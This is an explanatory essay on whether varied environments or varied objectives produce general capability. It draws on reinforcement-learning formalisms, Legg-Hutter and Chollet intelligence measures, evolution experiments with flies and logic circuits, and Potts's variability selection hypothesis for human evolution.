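# Does environmental variability, rather than breadth of objectives, produce general capability?

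## What counts as environment, objective and general capability

General capability is competence at kinds of task for which a learner had no training. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had almost none. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, pointed out that a change to the rules of chess would have left Kasparov a formidable player and Deep Blue useless until engineers modified it. Computer scientists want to know what kind of training produces the flexibility Deep Blue lacked, and biologists want to know under what conditions natural selection favours it. Two common answers are that the learner's environment has to vary and that its objectives do.

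The environment claim is that general capability comes from varied surroundings. A robot that only ever grasps a cup, but does so in thousands of kitchens with different lighting, floors and cups, cannot succeed by memorising one movement. The objective claim is that general capability comes from varied goals. A robot that never leaves one maze, but must sometimes find the exit, sometimes patrol the corridors and sometimes avoid traps, has to learn how the maze works and not just one route through it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) uses much the same pair of cases to distinguish environments from tasks.

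In the position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents will cope with unfamiliar worlds only if they are trained in worlds with different rules, and that adding tasks within a fixed world is no substitute. They also set out the rival view and concede that more goals may bring most of the practical benefit for an agent that will always work under the same rules. The disagreement is therefore mainly about agents that have to cope when the rules change.

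### Agents, policies and contexts

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. An agent observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Training is usually divided into episodes, each with a beginning and an end, such as one game or one attempt at the cup.

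The standard model of an environment and objective is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. The best policy has the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode.

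A single process of this kind describes one world with one goal, so it offers no way to talk about variety. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore work with the contextual Markov decision process, an extension that dates from 2015. At the start of each episode chance picks a context *c* from a distribution *p(c)*, and the context stays the same until the episode ends. It fixes the starting state (or the odds of each starting state), the dynamics, what the agent can see, and the reward. Only the set of actions is common to all contexts. A policy π then has an expected return across the whole collection:

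R(π) = E over *c* ~ *p(c)* of [ return of π in context *c* ]

The training distribution is the version of *p(c)* used during training. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, a random seed generates each level, and the seed is the context. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range. The generalisation gap is the drop in return from training levels to test levels. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone, since an agent that presses buttons at random will have a gap of about zero.

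### Splitting the context in two

*ConTraIRL* (2026), a paper on inferring rewards from expert behaviour, defines context as a pair, *c = (d, g)*. The dynamics factor *d* covers conditions such as friction or whether a joint works. The goal factor *g* is the desired behaviour, such as reaching a location or holding a speed. If we extend *d* to include layout, appearance, tools and other agents, environment variation means many values of *d* with *g* fixed. Objective breadth is the number and variety of values of *g*.

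The environment and the objective can change independently. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, describe an agent on an empty grid whose goal moves from its right side to its left. The rewards for its actions swap, but the actions still move it as before, so only the objective changes. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) does the opposite, varying gravity or friction while keeping the reward function fixed. Most practical problems combine both kinds of change. In Kirk and colleagues' driving example, the destination sets the reward, the weather changes what the car can see, and the road surface changes how it handles.

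Papers differ on whether the starting state belongs to the task or the environment. Luo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assign it to the task, along with the reward. Kirk and colleagues, however, describe the move from simulator to real robot, generally regarded as a change of environment, as shifting the distribution of states along with the dynamics. Suppose an experimenter starts a robot at a thousand different points in one building and always sends it to the same door. The robot has practised a thousand tasks if the starting state is part of the task, but one task in a thousand environments if everything except the reward belongs to the environment.

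### One objective or two

A deeper difficulty than how to classify the starting state is that the same training can be described as varying either the objective or the environment. For example, an agent might enter a room containing a red ball and a blue ball. It is rewarded for fetching the red ball in half the episodes and the blue ball in the other half, and a sign on the wall shows which colour is rewarded. The agent can be described as having two objectives, fetching red and fetching blue, or as having one objective, fetching the colour on the sign, in rooms with different signs. The observations, actions and rewards are identical under both descriptions, so success in training could serve as evidence for either the objective claim or the environment claim, depending on which description is used.

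Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, generalize this point. They assume that the agent's observations contain everything relevant to dynamics and reward. Because the context is fixed throughout each episode, whatever matters about it must already be visible in the first observation. If we treat the observations as the states, the whole family of worlds and goals becomes a single ordinary decision process, and the context only determines where the agent starts. Their example is Four Rooms, a small grid in which the doorways and the goal square move from one episode to the next. Since the agent sees a picture of the whole grid, a new goal is just a new opening picture. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, use a different argument to reach a similar result, that an agent able to observe the context faces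 a standard problem whose state is the pair (*s, c*).

Legg and Hutter noticed the same ambiguity in animal training. A dog's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it wants treats, but flexible in the broader sense that the trainer can reward any trick with a treat.

Zhang and colleagues count two environments as different only if some test policy would produce a different pattern of observations, actions and feedback in each. This usefully excludes worlds that differ only in hidden code. But their list of feedback signals includes rewards, so moving the reward from the red ball to the blue one would create a new environment, even though they classify goals under tasks. For hard cases, they use a practical rule based on whether a method mainly delivers a larger set of goals or a reusable world with changed rules. This rule is sensible enough for sorting papers, but it doesn't show that any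 real boundary between goals and environments falls in the same place.

### What an experiment can still test

Whether the best behaviour differs between contexts does not depend on how we label the parts of a training distribution. Suppose a sign in each room shows whether the red ball or the other ball is correct, and each is correct half the time. The correct ball gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. An agent that ignores the sign and picks red with probability *p* gets an average reward of ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is always ½, while an agent that reads the sign gets 1. Now suppose that red is always correct and the rooms differ only in their wallpaper. An agent that ignores the wallpaper gets 1, so a thousand wallpapers require no more behaviour than one does. When the best policies for two contexts conflict, no policy that ignores the context can be best in both, which is the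 reason Benjamins and colleagues give for treating context as something an agent may need to know. The number of environments or goals is therefore a poor guide to how much a training distribution requires of an agent.

Background details that are irrelevant to the task can still affect what an agent learns. Weltevrede and colleagues give the example of a cross-shaped grid where the agent must always reach the centre. In each of four training contexts, it starts on a different arm, against a different background colour. Along the best routes, colour perfectly predicts the correct move, so the agent can learn to choose moves by colour and then fail when tested on a white background. If it also explores the other arms during training, it sees each colour with every move, and colour no longer predicts the correct one. In this case, more experience of the same four contexts protects the agent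 against relying on colour, without new environments or goals.

It also matters whether the agent can tell which context it is in. Suppose there is no sign, and the agent gets ten tries per episode, with the balls put back after each. No policy can expect more than ½ on the first try. But an agent that switches colour only after a failure will be right on the other nine, for an expected total of 9.5, while one that cannot remember its last attempt averages 5. Hiding the context makes it useful to learn within the episode. For this reason, the policies that Kirk and colleagues consider can use the whole history of an episode, not just the latest observation.

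Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sufficiency that such an agent might need. Let *C* be the hidden context, *O* a stretch of early experience, and *Z* the agent's internal summary of that experience. The summary has observation sufficiency if I(*C*;*Z*) = I(*C*;*O*), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This means the summary keeps everything in the experience that helps to identify the context. The summary has control sufficiency if some policy using *Z* can earn as much reward as the best policy that knows *C*. An agent balancing a pole on a cart can work out the pole's mass from its first few swings, and it needs to because the mass affects how hard it should push. The agent can also identify the wallpaper, but doing so doesn't help it act. The two kinds of sufficiency differ by the information about the context that doesn't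 affect any decision.

Finally, environment and objective can be distinguished by which part of the context the experimenter varied. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held the goals fixed while adding worlds for language-model agents, then held the worlds fixed while adding goals. That comparison remains valid even if someone else would name the two treatments differently. Many older benchmarks do not allow it. In Procgen, for example, changing the seed changes the whole level, and the seed number does not show what changed. Benjamins and colleagues built their CARL library partly to address this problem. It lets researchers set gravity, friction or mass separately and see how far from the training values an agent's performance begins to fall.

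### Four outcomes that look alike

Researchers use "generalisation" for results of very different strength. The ball-fetching agent could show any of these:

- Robustness. It goes on fetching the red ball under new lighting or on a slippery floor, with much the same behaviour as before.
- Adaptation within a task family. In a room without a sign it tries red, earns nothing and switches to blue. It has found out which member of a familiar family of problems it is facing.
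- Transfer to new task families. Practice at fetching makes it better at stacking blocks, or quicker to learn. Transfer can also be negative, when the practice does harm.
- Broad competence. It does well on many unlike kinds of task that were absent from its training.

Only the last is general capability in the full sense, though transfer is a step towards it. A good score on fifty tasks from the training set is not evidence for any of these, however varied the tasks are. The test contexts limit what a study can establish. For instance, Gu and colleagues report that their method keeps its performance far outside the training regime on standard control problems, where the physics is what changes. This is good evidence of robustness or adaptation, but it doesn't show whether the agent would be useful for a different kind of job.

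Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, ranked generalisation in a similar way. The lowest degree, local generalisation, means handling new cases from a known distribution. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related activity, including situations the designers did not foresee, such as a robot walking into a strange kitchen and making coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. Chollet classed tests on unseen video game levels as local generalisation, because those levels come from the same generator as the training levels.

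He also gave a reason to distrust the amount of variation alone. Suppose a lookup table stores situations with good responses and, when it meets a new situation, returns the response for the nearest stored one. With enough examples, it could master any video game for which a computer can generate unlimited data, but it would generalise no better than it did at the start. A supporter of the environment claim therefore has to show that varied training does more than fill in such a table, which requires testing in situations very different from those in training.

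### Two measures of intelligence

The two best-known formal definitions of machine intelligence treat all this differently. Legg and Hutter condensed a large number of earlier definitions into one phrase, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with total reward capped at 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments get more weight, and ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight to about a thousandth. Deep Blue scores very low because it collects reward in one fairly complex environment and next to nothing elsewhere. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most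 reward after each observation would score higher.

In this framework, the agent receives its reward from the environment along with everything else it perceives, so each environment μ includes its own goal. Fetching red, fetching blue and fetching the colour on the sign are separate terms of the sum. A high Υ requires success across both different worlds and different goals, but the formula does not specify which of them a learner should practise on.

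The measure is also hard to apply in practice. Nobody can compute K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the definition as unsuitable for testing real agents directly. K also depends on which reference computer is chosen. Legg and Hutter expected reasonable choices to make little difference, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial".

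Chollet objects to measuring what an agent can do without asking what it cost to get there. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks. Stripped of subscripts, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ over *C* of P(*C*) · difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The threshold θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on it. *C* ranges over the courses of training that get the system to that level, and P(*C*) is the probability of each. Priors are the relevant information in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Difficulty means generalisation difficulty, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It is the share of a program good enough for the test, measured by length, that would still have to be written given the untrained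 system and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training.

The same agent can score high on Υ and low on Chollet's measure. Suppose a company trains an agent in a million generated worlds, and its Υ rises because it then performs well in a great many environments. On Chollet's measure, the million worlds count as experience in the denominator, to the extent that they were informative. If the test worlds closely resemble them, the numerator is also near zero, and the agent scores low because its skill came from training data. Still, Chollet's definition is no better than Υ at separating worlds from goals, because his tasks include both a generator of situations and a function that scores the responses.

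Legg and Hutter also disagree with Chollet about scope. They wanted one absolute scale for all agents, which Chollet thinks is a mistake because no learner is good at everything and human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest tour through a small set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest tour through the same points, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. The environment is the same in both tasks and only the objective differs, yet people are much less competent at the second.

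Chollet built ARC to make his definition usable. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2019 he judged that deep learning systems were capable only of local generalisation. By 2026, according to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models had nearly saturated the first version of the test, and two harder successors had followed. *PotARCin* examines whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired a rule it can reuse on closely related problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate concern that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. If so, a high score is evidence of transfer to one new family of tasks, and showing broad competence would require several different kinds of held-out tasks.

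## When changing conditions favour learning over fixed behaviour

An environment can change constantly without giving an animal any reason to learn. An animal might eat 100 meals in its life, choosing each time between two foods, one worth 1 unit of energy and the other worth nothing. A fixed eater inherits a taste for one food and never eats the other. A learner chooses at random for its first 10 meals, then eats only the food that turned out to be nourishing.

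If chance picks the good food afresh in each generation, the fixed eater gets either 100 units or none, depending on its taste, and averages 50. The learner gets about 5 units from its trial meals and 90 from the rest, or 95 in all. If the good food never changes, natural selection will have given the fixed eater the right taste, so it gets 100 units, while the learner still loses about 5 on trial meals. If chance picks the good food afresh at every meal, learning has no value, because both animals average 50 and the learner also uses energy to run its brain. Learning is an advantage when conditions change between generations but hold steady within a lifetime.

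### Predictability within and between lifetimes

"Environmental change" can mean that parents' conditions are a poor guide to their offspring's, or that an animal's early experience is a poor guide to the rest of its life. In a 1991 model by the behavioural ecologist David Stephens, the first kind of change makes learning more valuable because inherited habits become unreliable, while the second makes it less valuable because what the animal learns goes out of date.

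The food example can show how the two trade off. Let *f* be the share of meals at which the inherited taste is right, averaged over many generations. Let *r* be the share of later meals at which the food the learner settled on is still the good one, and let *c* be the cost of the learner's brain. The learner does better when

5 + 90*r* − *c* > 100*f*

If the inherited taste is right 70% of the time and the brain uses no resources, *r* has to exceed about 0.72 for the learner to win. A brain that uses 10 units raises the threshold to about 0.83. A learner with that brain cannot win once *f* is above 0.95, even if its lessons never go out of date.

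Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested a similar model on fruit flies. Their model also has two quantities. The fixity of the best action is how often a fly is right if it always makes the same choice, and the reliability of experience is how often it is right if it follows its experience. Learning should therefore spread when reliability is greater than fixity.

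The flies first met two surfaces for laying eggs, one of them laced with bitter quinine. They then chose where to lay when neither surface contained quinine, and the experimenters bred the next generation from eggs on only one surface. The experimenters controlled fixity by varying how often they bred from the same surface across generations, and reliability by varying how often the quinine had been on the surface they did not breed from. Over 30 generations, some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, in line with the model. Learning did best when experience was reliable and the surface used for breeding kept changing, while breeding from the same surface each generation favoured an unlearned preference.

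In later work, the same two researchers paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations of flies. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know without being taught, the reliability of each association in the flies' ancestry shaped what they could learn. Evolution had therefore produced an aptitude for learning particular associations rather than a general ability to learn. *Experimental evolution of cognition*, a page on the research group's website, Cognition on the Wing, lists the generalisation of learning among the questions the group studied with its evolved flies, but the populations died out during the pandemic shutdown.

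Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, note that such experiments are valuable because the alternative is to compare living species and guess what their ancestors faced. They add that models define change in different ways, but find a consensus among theorists that predictability and timescale are crucial to when learning evolves.

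### Plasticity, bet-hedging and fixed traits

The fixed eater is in more danger than its average intake suggests, because a lineage that gets no food in one generation dies out, however well it would have eaten in the next. An animal that can't learn could avoid this by eating both foods equally often, which gives it 50 units in every generation. Biologists call this conservative bet-hedging, because the animal accepts a mediocre result to avoid a disastrous one. In diversifying bet-hedging, a parent instead produces some offspring with each taste, so that some will survive whichever food is good. Both are responses to a variable environment that don't require any individual to adapt to it.

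Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated when each kind of response evolves. Their organisms live for five time steps and have to match their insulation, such as the thickness of a coat, to the temperature. The temperature rises and falls in a cycle:

E(*t*) = sin(2π*t* / *LR*)

Here *L* is the lifespan and *R* is the number of generations per cycle. Before each change, the organism receives a cue whose correlation with the coming temperature can range from 0 to 1. The goal of matching the temperature never changes, so this is strictly a study of environmental variation.

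An organism's genes set its basic insulation and determine whether it responds to cues, how strongly, and whether it does so only while developing or throughout life. They can also make a single genotype produce two types of individual. An organism's payoff falls exponentially with the total mismatch over its life. Developing the ability to respond costs 0.02 and each later adjustment costs 0.01, against a maximum payoff of 1. Botero and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of cycle length and predictability, with 5,000 organisms evolving for 50,000 generations. Different conditions produced different responses:

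| Conditions | What evolved | Example from nature |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change, good cues | Reversible plasticity: individuals adjust throughout life | Hibernation |
| Slower change, good cues | Irreversible plasticity: individuals adjust once, while developing | Water fleas that grow a helmet if predators are present |
| Fast change, poor cues | Bet-hedging | Bacteria that vary at random in whether they grow surface hairs |
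| Slow change, poor cues | Adaptive tracking: individuals are fixed, but mutation and selection shift the population | Gradual shifts in birds' breeding dates |

When the temperature was constant, the organisms evolved fixed insulation to suit it. Botero and colleagues also replaced the smooth cycle with random noise, which made little difference. With perfect cues the organisms became plastic in both cases, and with useless cues they evolved fixed insulation suited to the average temperature. How far they could anticipate the next change mattered much more than whether the changes formed a regular pattern.

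Flexible organisms were also vulnerable when conditions became slightly less predictable than those they had evolved in. In one set of runs, Botero and colleagues let population size vary and reduced the correlation between cue and temperature from 0.3 to 0.2. The organisms could no longer replace themselves, and most populations died out before the mutations needed for bet-hedging appeared.

The model shows when responding to cues is advantageous, but it does not include learning. A plastic organism inherits a straight-line rule from cue to insulation and cannot discover that another cue works better. Botero and colleagues suggest that cognition may be another form of reversible plasticity, citing studies that link it to intense, short-term and moderately predictable change. The timescale of change matters for claims that unstable habitats made human ancestors versatile, because populations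 in the model adapt through mutation when the climate shifts over thousands of generations.

The response can also change as evolution goes on. In *Coping with seasons*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2023) evolved simulated networks of genes that regulate one another. Diversifying bet-hedgers almost always appeared first, but conservative ones eventually displaced them. Petak and colleagues attribute this to the conservative bet-hedgers having robust networks, while the diversifying ones' networks were sensitive to disturbance. Prolonged exposure to seasons therefore favoured a less varied population.

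### Evolving circuits for changing goals

The best-known simulations in which variation builds a capacity for future adaptation come from Nadav Kashtan, Uri Alon and their colleagues. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, simple components that output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Enough of these gates can be wired together to compute any logical function. Each circuit's genome is a string of bits that specifies the wiring. The circuit has four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, and its fitness is the share of the 16 possible input combinations it answers correctly.

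In one experiment the researchers alternated between two goals:

- G1 = (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*)
- G2 = (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both goals require the same two XOR calculations but combine the results differently. Kashtan and Alon switched from one goal to the other every 20 generations, and called goals that change in this way "modularly varying goals".

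Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) summarise the results in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. Circuits that evolved under G1 alone were compact, typically with 10 gates, and had no recognisable modules. Those that evolved under alternating goals typically had 11 gates in three modules: one for each XOR and a third that combined them. When the goal changed, a few mutations rewired the third module and left the other two unchanged.

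Switching also made evolution faster, even though the target kept moving. The researchers counted the generations needed to get from random genomes to a perfect circuit. Let *T* be that number under a constant goal, and let the speed-up *S* be *T* divided by the number under switching goals. Across goals of increasing difficulty they found

*S* ∝ *T*^α, with α = 0.7 ± 0.1

so the benefit was greatest for the hardest problems. If one goal takes 100 times as long as another to reach under constant conditions, its speed-up is about 25 times as large, and under switching goals it takes only about four times as long.

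Goals that changed at random had much weaker effects. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reports that in the first of the original studies, random variation produced no modularity and a smaller speed-up than modular variation. In a follow-up that compared several kinds of random variation, there was sometimes no speed-up. Kashtan and colleagues make the stronger claim that random goals usually led to confusion and rarely to a speed-up.

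The circuit experiments vary the goal, although these papers use "goal" and "environment" almost interchangeably. A circuit always receives the same 16 input combinations, and only the required outputs change. G1 and G2 require different outputs for eight of the 16, so a perfect circuit for one gets only half the outputs right for the other. The inputs don't indicate which goal applies, so no single circuit can satisfy both. The speed-up is therefore evidence about breadth of objectives, specifically goals that share parts. It gives little support to the view that a changing environment is enough when the objective stays the same.

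### Why alternating goals can help

Kashtan and colleagues explain the speed-up with a model simple enough to solve by hand. An organism turns two inputs into two outputs, each a weighted sum of the inputs. The first output has weights *a* and *b*. Under one goal, the inputs are (1, 1) and this output should be 1, so any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 will work. Under the other goal, the inputs are (1, −1) and the output should again be 1, which requires *a* − *b* = 1. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 satisfy both. This solution is modular because the first output depends only on the first input.

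Weights also carry a small cost, ε(*a*² + *b*²). If the first goal stays in force, evolution soon reaches the line *a* + *b* = 1, where every point gives the right answer. It then creeps along the line towards the cheapest point, *a* = *b* = ½, which mixes the two inputs. Only the tiny cost drives this movement, so it takes a time proportional to 1/ε. When the goals alternate rapidly, the average penalty for errors is

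½[(*a* + *b* − 1)² + (*a* − *b* − 1)²] = (*a* − 1)² + *b*²

This penalty increases in every direction away from the modular solution, so no flat region slows evolution. The second goal provides information that the first lacks, and the population retains some of it between switches.

Like fetching the red and blue balls, these two goals can be described as one objective, which is to copy each input to the matching output. Under either description, the alternation is useful because each condition rules out solutions the other allows.

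Modularity can also arise without changing goals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) selected networks for performance and low connection costs. These networks were significantly more modular, and adapted faster to new conditions, than networks selected for performance alone. Kashtan's hand-solvable model gives the opposite result because its cost depends on the squares of the weights, so two connections of strength ½ have a lower total cost than one of strength 1. A fixed cost per connection would favour the single connection. A modular brain or genome is therefore weak evidence that its ancestors faced changing goals.

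Differences between places may not have the same effect as changes over time, because a world can vary a great deal without any particular lineage having to deal with that variety. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, Kashtan and colleagues evolved circuits in several neighbouring localities. Circuits evolved under one uniform goal were non-modular and as small as possible. According to Lorenz and colleagues, giving the localities different but related goals was not enough to change this. Modules appeared when local extinctions left places vacant, which favoured lineages that could quickly adapt to a neighbour's goal.

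### Generalising to new goals

Faster progress towards familiar goals does not imply an ability to handle new ones. *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) tested for that ability in logic circuits and in simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold into particular shapes. "Facilitated variation" is the idea that the way an organism is built makes random mutations more likely to produce useful changes. For example, a mutation that affects one growth signal can reshape a finch's whole beak while keeping it functional.

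After a few thousand generations of switching between goals, populations often needed only one generation to adapt to a goal they had faced before, usually through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a constant goal took about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations. The switching populations needed fewer of both because they had evolved "genetic triggers", positions in the genome where one mutation flips a whole module from one state to another. In RNA, a single mutation could turn an open loop into a closed hairpin.

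Parter and colleagues then set goals that neither population had met. Some goals recombined familiar parts, and others replaced a part with a new one, such as AND in place of XOR. They mixed the two populations in equal numbers and recorded whose descendants took over. When the goal recombined familiar parts, populations with a history of switching won about 75% of the circuit runs and 68% of the RNA runs. When the goal included a new part, they won about 70% of the circuit runs, but in RNA they adapted no faster than populations with a constant history.

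When the new goal was a random logical function, the advantage disappeared and each side was equally likely to win. Every goal in the circuits' history had the form *f*(*g*(*x*, *y*), *h*(*w*, *z*)), in which one part handles *x* and *y*, another handles *w* and *z*, and a third combines the results. The populations had learned to exploit this form, which only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs (less than 1%) have. They did generalise, but only within one family of tasks. The circuits also adapt as a lineage, through mutation, whereas the learner in the food example, like some neural networks, adapts within a single lifetime or episode.

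Adapting easily also had a drawback, because circuits that could do it usually had more gates than the best circuit for the current goal. When Parter and colleagues returned such a population to a constant goal, with even slight selection for smaller circuits, facilitated variation declined within a few tens of generations. This loss may not be inevitable. In Kumawat and colleagues' 2025 simulations of populations resembling asexual single-celled organisms, gains in the capacity to evolve seemed to persist through further mutation. According to ScienceAlert's *New evidence reveals evolution itself may actually be evolving*, those gains appeared only when the environment stayed the same for long enough between switches, ideally 30 generations. Parter and colleagues' models worked across a much wider range of switching times, spanning several orders of magnitude, though the researchers also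 expected very slow switching to act like a series of constant goals and very fast switching to leave no time to adapt.

*How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) explains both the successes and the failures in terms of overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it captures accidental details of its training examples and does badly on new ones. A lineage can likewise overfit to its past environments. Kouvaris and colleagues simulated gene networks that develop an embryonic pattern into an adult one. The 16 possible target patterns were all built from a common stock of sub-patterns, but the population met only three of the targets, in rotation. Many different networks can produce those three. Some store them as separate cases, as Chollet's lookup table would, while others capture the sub-patterns and can also produce targets the population has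 never met.

On this account, a lineage must meet several environments to generalise, but it may still fail to do so. Kouvaris and colleagues compare the rate at which environments switch to the learning rate of a training algorithm, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Adjusting the switching rate can improve the fit to past environments without improving the fit to future ones. Generalisation improves when something stops the network from reproducing the past too exactly, and they found that standard remedies for overfitting had useful biological counterparts. Random noise in the environment obscures accidental details of past environments. A penalty on connections favours simpler networks, which fits the result Clune and colleagues had obtained without changing goals. Too much noise or too strong a penalty would prevent the network from capturing real regularities.

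According to the overfitting account, the number of past environments matters less than how they relate to future ones. Three past environments that share a structure with future ones can be more useful than a hundred unrelated ones.

### Evolution without a stated goal

Circuits and gene networks evolve towards targets that researchers choose. Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute removed the targets. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes their simulated grid worlds, one of which had 1,024 × 1,024 squares and 10,000 agents. A small neural network controls each agent's actions. The agents need food and water to survive, and when they reproduce, their offspring's networks mutate randomly. The agents receive no reward and are not trained, so successful behaviour spreads only because agents that behave that way leave more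 descendants.

The researchers varied what the agents could sense and how large their world was. Some agents perceived only the square they stood on, while others could see nearby squares or had a compass-like sense of direction. Agents with better sensors reliably evolved long trips between food and water when the two were far apart. Better sensors also affected whether agents evolved the ability to fight rivals for resources. Useful behaviours came and went unpredictably in small worlds but tended to last in large ones. Walsman's explanation is that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out by an early accident or a harmful mutation, and so has more time to develop.

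Agents without a programmed goal can thus evolve several useful behaviours, although survival and reproduction still determine which behaviours last, much as a single broad objective would. There is less evidence in the study that environmental variability is the cause. The researchers compared large worlds with small ones and good sensors with poor ones, and Walsman's explanation for the benefit of size depends on the number of agents, which could rise without the world becoming more varied. The long trips also evolved in the worlds where they were useful, so they show adaptation to those worlds but not how the agents would manage in one with different rules.

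## Climate variability and brain size in humans and other animals

The human lineage is the best-known possible example of one that became versatile because its environment kept changing. Over the last five million years, the parts of East Africa where many human ancestors lived shifted repeatedly between wet and dry. During the same period, the lineage evolved larger brains, began making stone tools, and spread into almost every kind of habitat on land. Rick Potts, who directs the Smithsonian Institution's Human Origins Program, attributes this versatility to the unstable habitats, through a process he calls variability selection.

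### How unstable habitats could favour versatility

In a 2016 Climate.gov interview, *Climate and human evolution*, Potts recalled that he began work at Olorgesailie, an ancient lake basin in southern Kenya, in the mid-1980s as a firm believer in the savanna hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, upright walking, toolmaking and large brains evolved as adaptations to open country as Africa dried out and grassland spread. But the rock layers at Olorgesailie contained no sign of steady drying. A large lake had come and gone several times, with a volcanic eruption and a severe drought in between.

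The animal fossils didn't fit the savanna hypothesis either. Specialised grazers, including species of zebra, elephant and pig, dominated the area until they died out about half a million years ago, while smaller relatives that could change their diet survived. Among baboons, the giant grass-eating *Theropithecus* disappeared from most of East Africa, but *Papio*, which eats almost anything, still lives there.

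In *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (1998), Potts described how a changing environment could produce versatile animals. The climate and landscape change far more over many generations than within one lifetime, so different generations of a lineage live in very different habitats. Selection then becomes inconsistent, because a trait that helps in wet woodland may be a handicap when grass replaces the trees. Specialists do best while their habitat lasts but do badly when it disappears. After many reversals, the remaining genes are those that help animals cope with change, including changes that none of their ancestors faced.

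Suppose specialists double in number during each wet period and fall to a quarter during each dry one, while the number of generalists stays level. After one wet period, the specialists have a two-to-one advantage. After a full cycle they are at half their original number, and after five cycles at about 3%. The generalists win in the long run, provided the specialists don't drive them out during the first wet period. Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, acknowledge that this part of the hypothesis is controversial, and point to experiments with bacteria in which a less competitive lineage eventually won because it had more potential to adapt.

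Under the savanna hypothesis, by contrast, selection acts in the same direction for a very long time. Potts also distinguishes his hypothesis from one based on seasons, which every generation experiences and can adapt to as a regular pattern. His mechanism depends on much slower change. A typical wet-dry cycle in East Africa takes about 20,000 years, or roughly 1,000 human generations, but Botero and colleagues' simulated populations kept up with slow change through mutation alone. Variability selection therefore seems to need some changes that are too fast or too large for mutation alone to keep up with. Potts and Faith do report shorter swings at Olorgesailie, over thousands of years.

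An animal can also escape inconsistent selection by moving. If the woodland shifts 200 kilometres south and the animals go with it, their habitat has hardly changed. Potts accepts this, so he does not treat an unstable climate as enough evidence for his hypothesis. He also expects that human ancestors occupied an ever-wider range of habitats and that their important new traits appeared when conditions were least stable.

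### Eight stages of high variability

Potts and Faith added dates to the hypothesis by working out when Africa's climate should have been more variable. Earth's axis slowly wobbles, which strengthens and weakens the African monsoon over a 20,000-year cycle. The wobble has a larger effect when Earth's orbit is more elongated, and astronomers can calculate the orbit's shape for millions of years into the past. Potts and Faith predicted low climate variability whenever the orbit was unusually close to a circle and high variability the rest of the time. This gave them 32 high-variability stages in five million years. They concentrated on the eight longest, which each lasted more than 192,000 years and together cover 42.7% of the period.

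The timetable fits the physical evidence fairly well. In one long seabed core, the variability of dust blown from Africa and Arabia rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 boundaries between stages. Dark layers of Mediterranean mud, which formed when the Nile flooded, matched the predictions at 37 of 59 boundaries. At Olorgesailie, 21 of 30 major changes to the landscape occurred within one 200,000-year stage of high variability, and the other nine occurred in the remaining 500,000 years of the record.

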